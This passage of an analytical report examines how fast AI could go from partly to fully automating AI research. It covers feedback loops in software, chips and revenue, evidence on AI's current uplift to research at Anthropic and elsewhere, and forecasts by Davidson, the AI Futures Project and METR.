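They expect AI to take over the loops in this order, and the earlier loops to still be running when the later ones start. Their method then adds the values of r, so a combination of loops is more likely to accelerate than any of its parts. They put the chance of acceleration at 75% for software and chip technology together, and at 90% for all three loops. These estimates, which they call very rough, leave out regulation, war and anything else people might do to slow AI down.

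If the loops were independent, there would be an 83% chance that at least one of the software and chip technology loops could sustain an acceleration, and a 97% chance that at least one of all three could. The published figures are lower because the loops could all be weak for the same reason. Better chips and more chips are both less useful if extra computing power adds little to AI's intelligence, and all three loops are weaker if extra intelligence adds little to research. Davidson and colleagues conclude that very fast acceleration and no acceleration are both more plausible than they would be if the loops were independent.

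They also expect a full-stack explosion to be the least sudden kind, even though an extra loop can only add speed. A full-stack explosion would be needed only if software and chip design were too weak to produce an explosion by themselves, and the world would then have to wait for factories.

### Loops that are too weak alone

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) model how such loops combine. In their model economy, progress in one field of research makes other fields more productive, and higher output pays for more research. They show that growth can accelerate even if each loop is too weak to cause this alone.

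An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a 1% rise in AI capability speeds up further progress by 0.6% through software research and by 0.5% through revenue that pays for chips. With software research alone, doubling capability makes progress about 1.5 times as fast. But the next doubling requires twice as much progress, so it takes about 1.3 times as long. With both, doubling capability makes progress about 2.1 times as fast, so the next doubling takes slightly less time than the last.

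| Channels | Total strength | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.6 | 1.32 times | 47 years |
| Money | 0.5 | 1.41 times | 75 years |
| Both | 1.1 | 0.93 times | 7.5 years |

The example assumes that revenue turns into working chips immediately. If this conversion took two years, progress would at first slow almost as much as it does with software alone, and the ten doublings would take longer than 7.5 years.

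In larger networks where simple addition isn't enough, economists make a grid with a row and a column for everything that can accumulate, such as algorithms, chips and data. Each entry gives the percentage by which a 1% rise in one of them speeds up additions to another. The general condition for acceleration is that the grid's dominant eigenvalue is greater than 1. This number measures how strongly the whole network amplifies growth once everything in it grows in the proportions that the links produce.

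Suppose better algorithms don't speed up algorithmic progress and better chips don't speed up chip progress, but a 1% improvement in algorithms speeds up chip progress by 2%, and a 1% improvement in chips speeds up algorithmic progress by 0.6%. If algorithms improve by 1% and chips by 1.83%, algorithmic progress speeds up by about 1.1% and chip progress by 2%. Each speed-up is about 1.1 times the improvement in the same field, so the eigenvalue is about 1.1 and growth accelerates. Neither field could accelerate alone, but the strong link from algorithms to chips makes up for the weak link from chips to algorithms.

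The economists base their own estimates on past returns to research and the share of income that goes to workers. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the work by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, reports that explosive growth would require AI to do only 13% of the tasks in every sector. At 8%, long-run growth would be twice as fast as without AI. Automating a task in chip research moves the economy about ten times as far toward explosive growth as automating a task in the production of ordinary goods, because returns have diminished much less in chip research than elsewhere.

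The 13% figure depends heavily on an assumption about bottlenecks. The model sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 1, so a shortage of human work never caps output. With an elasticity below 1, bottlenecks would be stricter, and growth would trail off unless AI kept taking over new tasks fast enough.

A forecaster also cannot work out the length of a takeoff from the threshold. Just above the threshold, growth might take "many decades" to become extreme. In another illustrative case, AI does all software research and a small share of the work elsewhere, and the model reaches infinity within six years. Both cases are explosions by the model's definition. The 13% threshold is also below the 20% at which Davidson's takeoff interval starts, so an economy could in theory cross the threshold before the takeoff had begun by that measure.

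### Evidence that the money loop is working

80,000 Hours reports that leading AI companies' revenue has risen about four- to fivefold a year, while their computing power has risen three- to fourfold. The revenue figures are best treated as unaudited, since developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic are private and outsiders rely mostly on announcements and press reports. The world's stock of AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling about every seven months.

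At face value, each doubling of a company's computing power has come with 1 to 1.5 doublings of revenue. That would be enough to sustain the loop if the extra computing power had caused all the extra revenue. But better algorithms, new products and customers who were slow to adopt earlier models must account for some of it. Revenue also has to cover the cost of serving customers, and a company that spends most of its revenue on that has little left for chips.

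Investors can fill that gap, and have done so on a very large scale. Caballero (2026) explains how even an overvaluation could have lasting effects in *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*. In his model, AI equipment shifts income towards its owners, who save a large share of it. Their savings lower interest rates over time, which makes it easier to finance more equipment. The economy could therefore settle at either a low or a high level of AI investment. Realistic share prices would not move it from the low level to the high one, but a temporary boom could, because high valuations lead companies to build more.

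If this is right, AI shares could be in a bubble and a takeoff could still happen. The boom could pay for the chips before revenue justified them, and the chips would still be there after share prices fell. But a crash that came too early could interrupt the loop for years. The model shows only that such a path is possible, not that the present boom is on it.

### What could slow the supply of chips

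One company can spend extra revenue on chips without affecting their price much, but the whole industry cannot. Suppose all developers together double their spending in a year when factories can deliver only 50% more chips. The average price of a chip then rises by a third, and half of the extra spending goes to higher prices. High prices encourage manufacturers to expand, but the new factories open years later.

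Cunningham and colleagues name electricity, capital and the growth of the wider economy as possible limits on future computing power. At its present growth rate, computing power would reach these limits quickly. If chips did 40% more work per unit of electricity each year (an illustrative figure), a 3.3-fold annual increase in computing power would still multiply electricity use by about 2.4 each year, or about 13 over three years. Power stations and grid connections can take as long to build as chip factories, and AI can do little to speed up permits and construction.

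The financial arithmetic is similar. If the computing power a dollar buys rises by 35% a year, spending has to grow about 2.4-fold a year to keep up. An industry that spent $500 billion in one year would spend over $7 trillion three years later, in a world economy of roughly $100 trillion. Investors might provide that much money if AI were replacing a large share of human work, but probably not if it still affected only AI research.

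Memory chips could also be a limit, because AI processors need them to hold the model and supply data. Manufacturers mostly make memory chips and processors in separate factories. If processor output tripled but memory output only doubled, companies could complete at most twice as many systems, unless designers used less memory in each. Spending more on processors would not help until memory production caught up.

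The supply chain also gives more governments a chance to slow a takeoff. Davidson and colleagues note that most AI chips are in the United States, but that making better chips would also depend on countries such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. A large expansion of factories, mines and power plants might involve China and the Gulf states as well.

### From months to years

The effect of chips on takeoff length depends on how fast the software loop improves software. Suppose full automation of AI research requires effective compute to rise 1,000-fold from the start of the takeoff. The table assumes that the computing power of the largest training runs grows as fast as the world's stock of chips. A 27-fold gain in software in one year would equal three years of progress at 3-fold a year.

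| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Fixed number of chips | Computing power growing 3.3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 17 years | 4.3 years |
| 3-fold | 6.3 years | 3.0 years |
| 27-fold | 2.1 years | 1.5 years |

Growth in chips shortens the takeoff by almost 13 years if software progress fades, but by only about seven months if software progress triples in speed. Some of this growth would happen without any feedback from AI, because companies have already ordered chips and started building data centres. But in a takeoff that lasted several years, the growth could hardly continue unless AI earned enough to pay for it.

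Davidson and colleagues describe three scenarios they find fairly plausible. In the gradual one, neither software nor chip research can sustain an acceleration. Progress starts at about its 2020–2024 pace and accelerates as AI and robots build more factories. In the "bumpy" one, software rapidly improves by a factor of about 1,000 and then slows, and the chip loops bring a second acceleration later. In the rapid one, software improves at least a million-fold within months. The resulting AI finds ways to design chips and build factories much faster, so the slower loops take over without a noticeable pause.

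80,000 Hours contrasts software-led explosions of three to 12 months with slower takeoffs of five to 20 years, driven mostly by chips and robots. The longer range includes the transformation of science and industry, so it covers more than the time from partial to full automation of AI research. In the bumpy scenario, AI research might go from partial to full automation before the first new factory opened, even though AI's largest effects were still many years away.

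The delays roughly indicate which loops a forecast needs to include. At the present growth rate, the stock of AI chips would rise by only about a third during a three-month takeoff, and almost all of the new chips would come from factories that already existed. If growth continued at that rate through a five-year takeoff, the stock would rise almost 400-fold. That would require new factories, new power stations and several rounds of investment paid for by AI's earnings.

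## How much AI speeds up AI research today

All the feedback loops get stronger as AI contributes more to research, so a forecast of takeoff length needs some idea of how much it contributes now. Published figures seem to contradict each other, mainly because they measure four different things: the share of code AI writes, the share of research tasks it does, the uplift to a researcher (how much more one person gets done with AI), and the uplift to the pace of progress (how much faster AI improves).

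### How 80% of the code can bring 3% more progress

Suppose that, without AI, each member of a research team spends 10 hours a week writing code and 30 hours choosing experiments, interpreting results and discussing them. AI then starts to write 80% of the code, which used to take eight hours, so it now does a fifth of the team's work. But each researcher spends three hours a week telling the AI what to write and checking the result. Work that used to take 40 hours therefore takes 35, so each researcher gets about 14% more done in the same time.

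Research also needs experiments, and the team has no more chips than before. If labour and experiments are equally important and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, research output rises by only 7%. If half of AI progress comes from better software and half from larger training runs, overall progress speeds up by about 3%.

If AI also took over most of the other 30 hours of work, progress would speed up far more, but AI's share of the code would still be 80%. Forecasters can therefore infer very little about the pace of progress from that share alone.

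### Code and tasks at the developers

Anthropic can trace more than 80% of the code it merges into production to its Claude models. That figure is probably conservative, because the tracing has gaps and other automatic tools produced some of the remaining lines. The company's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but their estimate includes scripts and experimental code.

The typical Anthropic engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Some of the extra code is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. Counting it as four years of saved labour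 would exaggerate the benefit, because the company would probably never have assigned anyone to the job.

Anthropic built a prototype R&D Automation Index to measure AI's share of tasks, using a scale from Epoch AI. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, the scale runs from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where it works with no human involvement. At level 3, AI does large parts of the work under close direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. By Anthropic's measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, and more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above.

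None of the work was at level 5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that AI at this level would have to identify a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy the solution. Anthropic rated the work from Slack messages and other internal records, so outsiders cannot check the ratings. The 26% does not measure time saved, since a task that AI leads can still take up much of a supervisor's day.

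Supervision already seems to be a serious constraint. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that in August, AI agents working interactively with staff logged six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, which cites the same research. If the six hours include this waiting, agents actively work only about 1.2 hours for every hour an employee works.

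Staff also spend more of their effort managing the agents. Setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Anthropic reports that reviewing code has become a bottleneck now that AI produces so much of it, as Amdahl's law would predict.

OpenAI's 100-fold rise in the share of research compute used for internal coding by AI is harder to interpret, because outsiders do not know the starting share. Cunningham and colleagues reasonably take the growth as a sign that AI has become dramatically more valuable in research, but they cannot calculate an uplift from it. OpenAI and Google have also said that their staff use AI in almost all technical work, but such statements do not show how much the staff gain from it.

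### What AI achieves in tests

Anthropic tests each new Claude model by having it speed up the code that trains a small AI model as much as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that the size of the gain depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so the result doesn't imply a 52-fold gain in real training. The comparison between models is more informative, because they all started from the same code.

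In a second experiment, which gave AI more freedom, Anthropic asked a group of agents whether a weak model could reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. It scored them by how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing power. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

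Judgment is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher took an unhelpful detour, and asked its models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated the suggestions from the best model of November 2025 better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and those from Mythos Preview better 64% of the time.

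Cunningham and colleagues list this rise among the best evidence for an acceleration. But Anthropic had deliberately selected moments when people chose badly. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The rise shows that AI judgment is improving, but the result from the separate set is a good reason not to conclude that it is now better than the researchers'.

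AI is also weak at complex debugging. According to developers' own reports, reviewed by Cunningham and colleagues, models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem but seldom solve complex debugging problems. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced OpenAI researchers can complete in hours or days. Agents also showed limits in the NanoGPT speedrun, where they did well at first and then levelled off.

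### What a researcher gains

Randomised trials measure most directly how much AI speeds up work. In 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers work on real tasks in their own projects and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. They took 19% longer with AI, although they believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. The models in that trial are long out of date, so it is poor evidence about how much AI helps today, but it is still a good reason to distrust people's estimates of how much AI speeds them up.

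Most newer figures are estimates of that kind. In a METR survey from May 2026, technical workers reported that AI raised their productivity by a factor of 1.4 to 2. If they overestimated by as much as the developers in the trial did, the true factor would be roughly 1 to 1.4. It might well be higher than that, because agents have improved and people have learned to use them, but a survey can't show whether it is.

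Anthropic's figures are much higher. In March 2026, it polled 130 employees on its research teams about their output on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median respondent estimated that they could produce about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be "somewhat lower", partly because of METR's findings about self-assessment. By October, some employees put their speed-up as high as 12-fold in informal Slack polls.

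*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, questions the 4x figure. Estimates of productivity uplift can be too high because people use AI for low-value tasks they would not otherwise have done. The paper's author would expect advanced AI considerably sooner if the uplift turned out to be much higher than he thinks, and he guesses that some people at Anthropic would expect it later if the uplift turned out to be lower. Better measurements could therefore bring their forecasts closer together.

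Such measurements also matter for safety decisions. When Anthropic assessed whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do the work of its entry-level researchers, the model had already reached the top of most autonomy tests. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the company then relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

Wilmers and colleagues measured employees' output instead of relying on people's impressions. They followed the same employees over time and found that each person's output rose as they adopted new AI tools, so the result can't be explained by the most productive people using the most AI. But the rise might also reflect employees adopting a tool just when a suitable project came along, and output measured in code, contracts or sales is not the same as research progress.

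Even if AI really made every researcher four times as productive, AI progress would speed up by less than fourfold. If the number of experiments stayed the same, research output would rise 1.6-fold with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between researchers' work and experiments, and twofold with an elasticity of 1. If software accounts for half of all progress, the overall pace would then rise by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5.

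### Has the pace itself risen?

The most common measure of the pace of AI progress is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. A statistical method estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability at the same time, so researchers can compare models that took different tests. Anthropic calculates its own version from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, according to the reference page *Epoch AI*.

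In April 2026, Anthropic's index of AI capabilities seemed to show a sharp acceleration. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports two estimates by the company. If the trend changed with Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a factor of 1.86. If it changed with Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, growth rose from 15.7 points a year to 67.4, a factor of 4.28. The second estimate depends largely on Mythos Preview, which came two months after Opus 4.6 and scored about eight points higher. That single jump could reflect a larger training run, in which case the pace might have fallen back afterwards.

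The writer Ramez Naam argues that the rate of progress has not kept climbing. He also converted Mythos Preview's score to the public index's scale and found a less impressive jump. Epoch AI's findings support his main point. The best score on the public index has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year, while models that do not reason step by step before answering improved by only 6 points a year. On this evidence, progress sped up when reasoning models arrived and has been steady since.

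AI may still be contributing even though the pace is steady, because progress might have slowed without it. The public index also covers the whole industry, so a single company could speed up without changing the trend much.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the strongest evidence that AI has sped up AI research. METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing staff and reviewing data on training, computing power and unreleased models. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, METR concluded that Anthropic now makes progress about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace.

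Anthropic's index puts the acceleration of progress at a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR found that growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI in research, though with great uncertainty. On that estimate, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is consistent with Anthropic's finding in September that AI had not brought a sustained doubling of the company's pace of progress.

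The 1.9 figure is very close to the 1.86 that Anthropic estimated in April with the break at Opus 4.5. If the two calculations are comparable, the higher pace has lasted another six months, so Mythos Preview was not an isolated jump. But the pace has not clearly risen further, which is partly compatible with Naam's argument. A single rise in speed shortens a takeoff, but much less than a continuing rise would.

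METR names several limits of its estimate. The index consists of tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the present pace look faster by comparison. However, an estimate of the current pace could soon be too low if AI takes over more of the research. Anthropic's researchers now mostly use AI as an assistant, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions could become more important soon.

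Readers also have to trust METR more than they normally would, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR adds that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a reply from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies accelerate too.

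### A calibration of the loop

An uplift of 1.7 measures how much AI helps now. Whether that help can sustain an acceleration depends on how much more the next improvement in AI will bring. Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calculation of this in September 2026, before METR's assessment. They multiply three quantities:

loop strength = return to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × effect of algorithmic efficiency on the ECI

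If the product is above 1, the acceleration is self-sustaining.

The return to research is the ratio r from the Jones equation. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples every year. The staff of leading developers and the chips available for experiments have also roughly tripled every year, so they set the return at 1. This estimate is uncertain because companies report total staff, not the number of researchers, and outsiders don't know how companies divide spending among the inputs. The estimate also leaves out the rapid growth in computing power for AI researchers. Including it would raise the growth of research effort and lower the return.

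The third quantity is the best measured. Across past models, each 2.7-fold increase in training compute has gone with a rise of about 6.5 ECI points, or about 15 points for a tenfold increase. Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. Under that assumption, a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency and a 4.5-fold yearly gain in training compute would together add about 17 points a year, which is fairly close to the 14 that Epoch AI has observed. But Gundlach and colleagues found that some algorithms help large models more than small ones, so better algorithms and more compute are not interchangeable.

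With these two values, the loop sustains itself if each additional ECI point raises research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

The actual gain per point is the least certain input. Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any uplift. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If uplift rose from nothing to the fourfold gain reported in Anthropic's poll, each point added about 9%. The strength of the loop is then 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or nearly 0.6.

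This calculation mixes two models, since the staff estimated their uplift from Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8. It also treats an uplift to researchers as an equal uplift to research effort, which includes experiments. Both the authors and Anthropic think the fourfold figure is too high. The table repeats the calculation with other values for the rise in research effort over the same 16 points.

| Rise in research effort | Gain per ECI point | Loop strength |
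|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 2% | 0.14 |
| 2-fold | 4% | 0.28 |
| 4-fold | 9% | 0.56 |
| 12-fold | 16% | 1.01 |

The first two rows use the ends of the range in METR's survey. The last row uses the highest answers in Anthropic's October polls. Its figure would be too high even if those answers were right, because the model that staff were using by then had probably gained more than 16 points.

The result is just as sensitive to the return to research. If efficiency improves 10-fold a year, as Ho estimated in 2026, rather than threefold, the return is about 2.1 and the loop strength rises from 0.56 to about 1.2, which is above the threshold. If efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year, the loop strength falls to about 0.5. The conclusion that the loop does not yet sustain itself is therefore plausible but uncertain. Two of the paper's authors, writing for METR, call the calibration "very loose" and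 "a first draft".

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a way to estimate the gain per point without surveys. Older research on the trade-off between training and inference implies that one more ECI point has about the same effect as running 15–30% more copies of the AI. If a company divides its budget sensibly, the effect of those copies on research effort is proportional to the share of research spending that goes to running AI. With a share of 10%, each point would add only 1.5–3% to research effort, and the loop strength would be 0.1–0.2. Even if each point were equivalent to 30% more copies, the loop would sustain itself only if the company spent about half of its research budget on running AI. No laboratory has published this share, and the trade-off estimate dates from 2023 and combines studies of different tasks and models.

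### Why a loop below the threshold still matters

A strength of 0.6 can have a large effect. Suppose growth in staff and chips would by itself raise efficiency by 1%. The feedback then adds 0.6%, that gain adds another 0.36%, and so on, until the total reaches 2.5%. With a strength of 0.9, the total would be 10%. A takeoff could therefore become much shorter before the loop reached the threshold, as long as people kept adding researchers and chips. The full effect would take time to build, because each round requires new research.

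Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is getting stronger, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. Their 9% is an average over 16 points, so the recent figure could be higher. If the first eight points raised research effort only 1.3-fold and the last eight brought the total to fourfold, each of the later points would have added about 14%, for a current loop strength of 0.9. Chan and colleagues also judge that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

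The trend could also reverse. AI would add less per point if it had already taken over the tasks that are easiest to automate, or if researchers were waiting for chips. The rise in supervision at Anthropic may be an early sign of such a limit.

### What developers could publish

Most of this uncertainty is about facts that the companies know or could find out. Cunningham and colleagues list data that they think developers could share.

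| Data | What forecasters could estimate |
|---|---|
| Training compute of models released since 2024 | Growth in algorithmic efficiency |
| Research staff by role and seniority | Growth in human research effort |
| Spending on AI that does research, over time | How much AI labour adds to research effort |
| Total research spending, with an index of input prices | Growth in research effort as a whole |
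| Share of technical advances that AI produces | AI's contribution to discoveries, as opposed to code |
| Results of AI, people and mixed teams on real training problems | How much people still add |

A randomised trial inside a company would give the best estimate of the gain per ECI point. Some teams would get a newer model and others an older one, and the company would compare their progress. If the models were only one point apart, the trial would have to detect a difference of 15%, which would be difficult because research output varies so much between teams. If they were ten points apart, a loop at the threshold would make the teams with the newer model more than four times as productive. A trial could detect that with far fewer teams, although staff might resent having to use a model many months out of date.

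Surveys of managers would be cheaper. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking how much more progress a team would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. The answers would be subjective, but managers regularly have to choose between hiring and buying chips. Interviews with staff could also show which parts of research AI still does badly.

Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring standard reports to officials and independent auditors on the share of research contributions that come from AI and how fast efficiency is improving. McCandlish has promised that Anthropic will publish its own analysis of how fast its models are improving. He is concerned about giving competitors a guide to faster research, which is a good reason to keep particular methods secret. That concern applies much less to totals, such as the share of a research budget spent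 on running AI, which would help forecasters without revealing how the company trains its models.

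## Forecasts of how long the interval will be

Published forecasts of takeoff length range from a few months to more than 20 years, partly because forecasters disagree about how much AI will speed up AI research and partly because they measure different intervals. Most forecasters estimate how much progress separates the start of the interval from its end, and then how quickly developers will make that progress with AI's help.

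### Davidson's compute-centric model

In 2023, Davidson estimated the time from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. His best guess was that the second kind of AI would need 10,000 times as much effective compute to train, though he considered anything from 10 to 100 million times plausible. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's, and he guessed that two more improvements of that size might be enough, or about 100,000 times as much compute. Comparisons of brain size and intelligence suggested only about 100 times as much.

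He then estimated how fast developers would cross the gap. With human investment alone, a simple calculation gave eight years, and a fuller model with more bottlenecks gave 12. Adding AI's help with research cut the 12 years to five. He also ran 10,000 simulations with inputs drawn from plausible ranges, which gave the median of 2.9 years for tasks in the whole economy and 4.3 for tasks in AI software and hardware research. For the research tasks, the middle 80% of results ranged from 1.6 to 14.6 years. An undated *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median of 3.6 years for the whole economy.

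Davidson's own forecast for research tasks was five years, with an 80% range of one to 25 years. He lengthened the model's typical result because the model left out delays in deploying AI and the work of gathering data. He also gave more weight to takeoffs of under a year because a sudden jump in ability might carry AI across most of the gap.

When he varied one input at a time, the computing power needed to train human-level AI affected the length of the interval most. The size of the gap came next, followed by the penalty for duplicated effort and the returns to software research. He set those returns at 1.25 doublings of efficiency for each doubling of cumulative spending, which is close to later estimates of r.

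Davidson's assumptions about speed have proved less accurate. He assumed that software efficiency doubled every two and a half years, which he called a conservative choice. A threefold yearly gain means a doubling about every seven and a half months. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) notes that computing power also grew faster than he expected. With newer data, his model predicts human-level AI in the late 2020s or early 2030s instead of around 2040.

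The estimated length of the interval should shrink too. If algorithms improve threefold a year and training compute grows 4.5-fold, crossing a 10,000-fold gap takes about 3.5 years without help from AI, compared with eight years in Davidson's simple calculation. He found that AI's help made the crossing about 2.5 times as fast, which would reduce the 3.5 years to 1.4. This update is rough because it keeps his guess about the gap and assumes that training compute keeps growing at its recent pace.

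### A year from superhuman coder to superintelligence

Kokotajlo and Lifland made their 2025 forecast for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop over the following few years. They divided the path from a superhuman coder to artificial superintelligence into three steps. For each step, they estimated how long people would take without AI's help and with a fixed supply of chips, and how much AI would speed up the work.

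| Milestone | Speed-up of software progress | Time people alone would need to reach the next milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 times | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 times | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 times | 95 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 times | |

The central values add up to 118 years of human work. If the speed-up rises by the same percentage with each unit of progress, the three steps take roughly 5, 3.5 and 2 months. The published simulation, with wide uncertainty about each input, gives a median of about a year for the whole path.

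Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times as fast. Researchers would still have to choose experiments, wait for them to run and interpret the results, and these bottlenecks limit the overall speed-up to five. A superhuman AI researcher could also choose the experiments and interpret the results, so AI research would then be fully automated. The median forecast for getting from a superhuman coder to this milestone is about four months, with a 10% chance that it takes more than about a year. Four forecasters from FutureSearch, a forecasting company, gave a median of nearly seven months.

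These short times apply to the end of the interval, after AI has automated coding. They are also conditional on a superhuman coder arriving in March 2027 and on no growth in training compute. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the team considered 2027 one of the most likely years for the takeoff, which does not mean they expected it by then.

The 80% range for when superintelligence arrives runs from June 2027 to after 2100, largely because the last step is estimated to take 95 years, with a range of 2.4 to a million years.

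### The AI Futures Model and its updates

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues replaced that forecast in December 2025 with a new model from the AI Futures Project. The model starts from an "automated coder", meaning AI so useful that the leading company would rather give up its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. It then tracks "research taste", which is skill at choosing research directions and at selecting and interpreting experiments.

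The main question after full automation is whether improvements in AI's research taste can keep speeding up research by themselves. The answer depends on how much more the best researchers achieve per experiment than typical ones, how quickly AI's taste improves, and how quickly ideas become harder to find. In the 2025 takeoff forecast, each doubling of AI's speed-up took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. With Lifland's central inputs to the newer model, taste alone makes each doubling take 1.2 times as long as the one before.

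If the first doubling takes six months, five doublings take about 17 months under the older assumption and 45 under the newer one. The full model predicts faster progress than this because it also includes better coding and growing computing power. In 38% of simulations, taste alone makes each doubling shorter than the last. Growth in computing power also makes very slow takeoffs less likely, because a feedback loop that would stall with a fixed supply of chips can continue when new ones are added.

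With Lifland's inputs, the model gave a 26% chance of going from automated coder to superintelligence in under a year and a 43% chance of doing so in under three years. He raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's contributions to chips and the wider economy. His median was therefore between one and three years. Kokotajlo also adjusted the model's results towards faster takeoffs, although he trusted the model less for takeoff speed than for when takeoff would begin.

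*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by April 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their median dates for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks also moved about a year and a half earlier. Both forecasters therefore expected the interval to start sooner but to last about as long as they had previously thought.

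In August, the AI Futures Project updated its forecast to include the time needed to train new models, which made the predicted takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. It also published a simpler way to predict when an automated coder will arrive. Kokotajlo estimated that AI currently doubles the output of software engineers at AI companies, that the gain above normal output doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to 20 times normal output. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19 times normal output, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

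That puts the automated coder in spring 2028. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* gives Kokotajlo's median for full automation of AI research as the end of 2028. The median dates for partial automation (August 2026) and full automation are about two and a third years apart, though this gap may differ from his median for the length of the interval.

### How much progress would fit into one year

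In 2025, Davidson and Houlden estimated how many years of progress at the 2020–2024 pace would occur in the first year after full automation, rather than how long it would take to reach a milestone.

In Davidson and Houlden's central case, software progress immediately becomes eight times as fast, and r starts at 1.2 and falls as software approaches its limits. By a rough calculation from these inputs, software efficiency would double about 13 times in the first year if it previously tripled every year and extra researchers did not duplicate each other's work. That is a little over eight years of software progress at the previous rate. It is equivalent to about four years of overall AI progress, because Davidson and Houlden attribute only half of past progress to software.

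Almost all of this comes from the initial jump. In the calculation, progress speeds up for the first few months and then slows, so its average pace over the year is close to the pace at the start. If automation made progress only four times as fast at first, the year would produce roughly two years of overall progress. The forecast therefore depends more on how useful the first automated researchers are than on whether r is slightly above 1. It does not cover how long partial automation will last before that year begins.

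### METR's eight inputs

METR's model from February 2026 has eight inputs, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Its median forecast for 99% automation of AI research is late 2032, nearly seven years after the model's starting point in January 2026. METR's note also gives the median as mid-2032, which is the basis for the figure of six and a half years cited earlier. Most simulations reach 99% by the early to mid-2030s.

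The model cautiously assumes that there are strict bottlenecks between tasks, that AI never reaches 100% automation, and that it never develops superhuman research judgment. In most simulations, research output still grows 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035. This is some evidence that enormous acceleration does not require superhuman research judgment.

METR calls this a forecast of timelines rather than takeoff, because it uses "takeoff" for what happens after AI research is automated. But the interval from partial to nearly full automation matters most here, and few other forecasts cover it directly.

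### Which lengths can be compared

| Forecast | Start | End | Central length | Range | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
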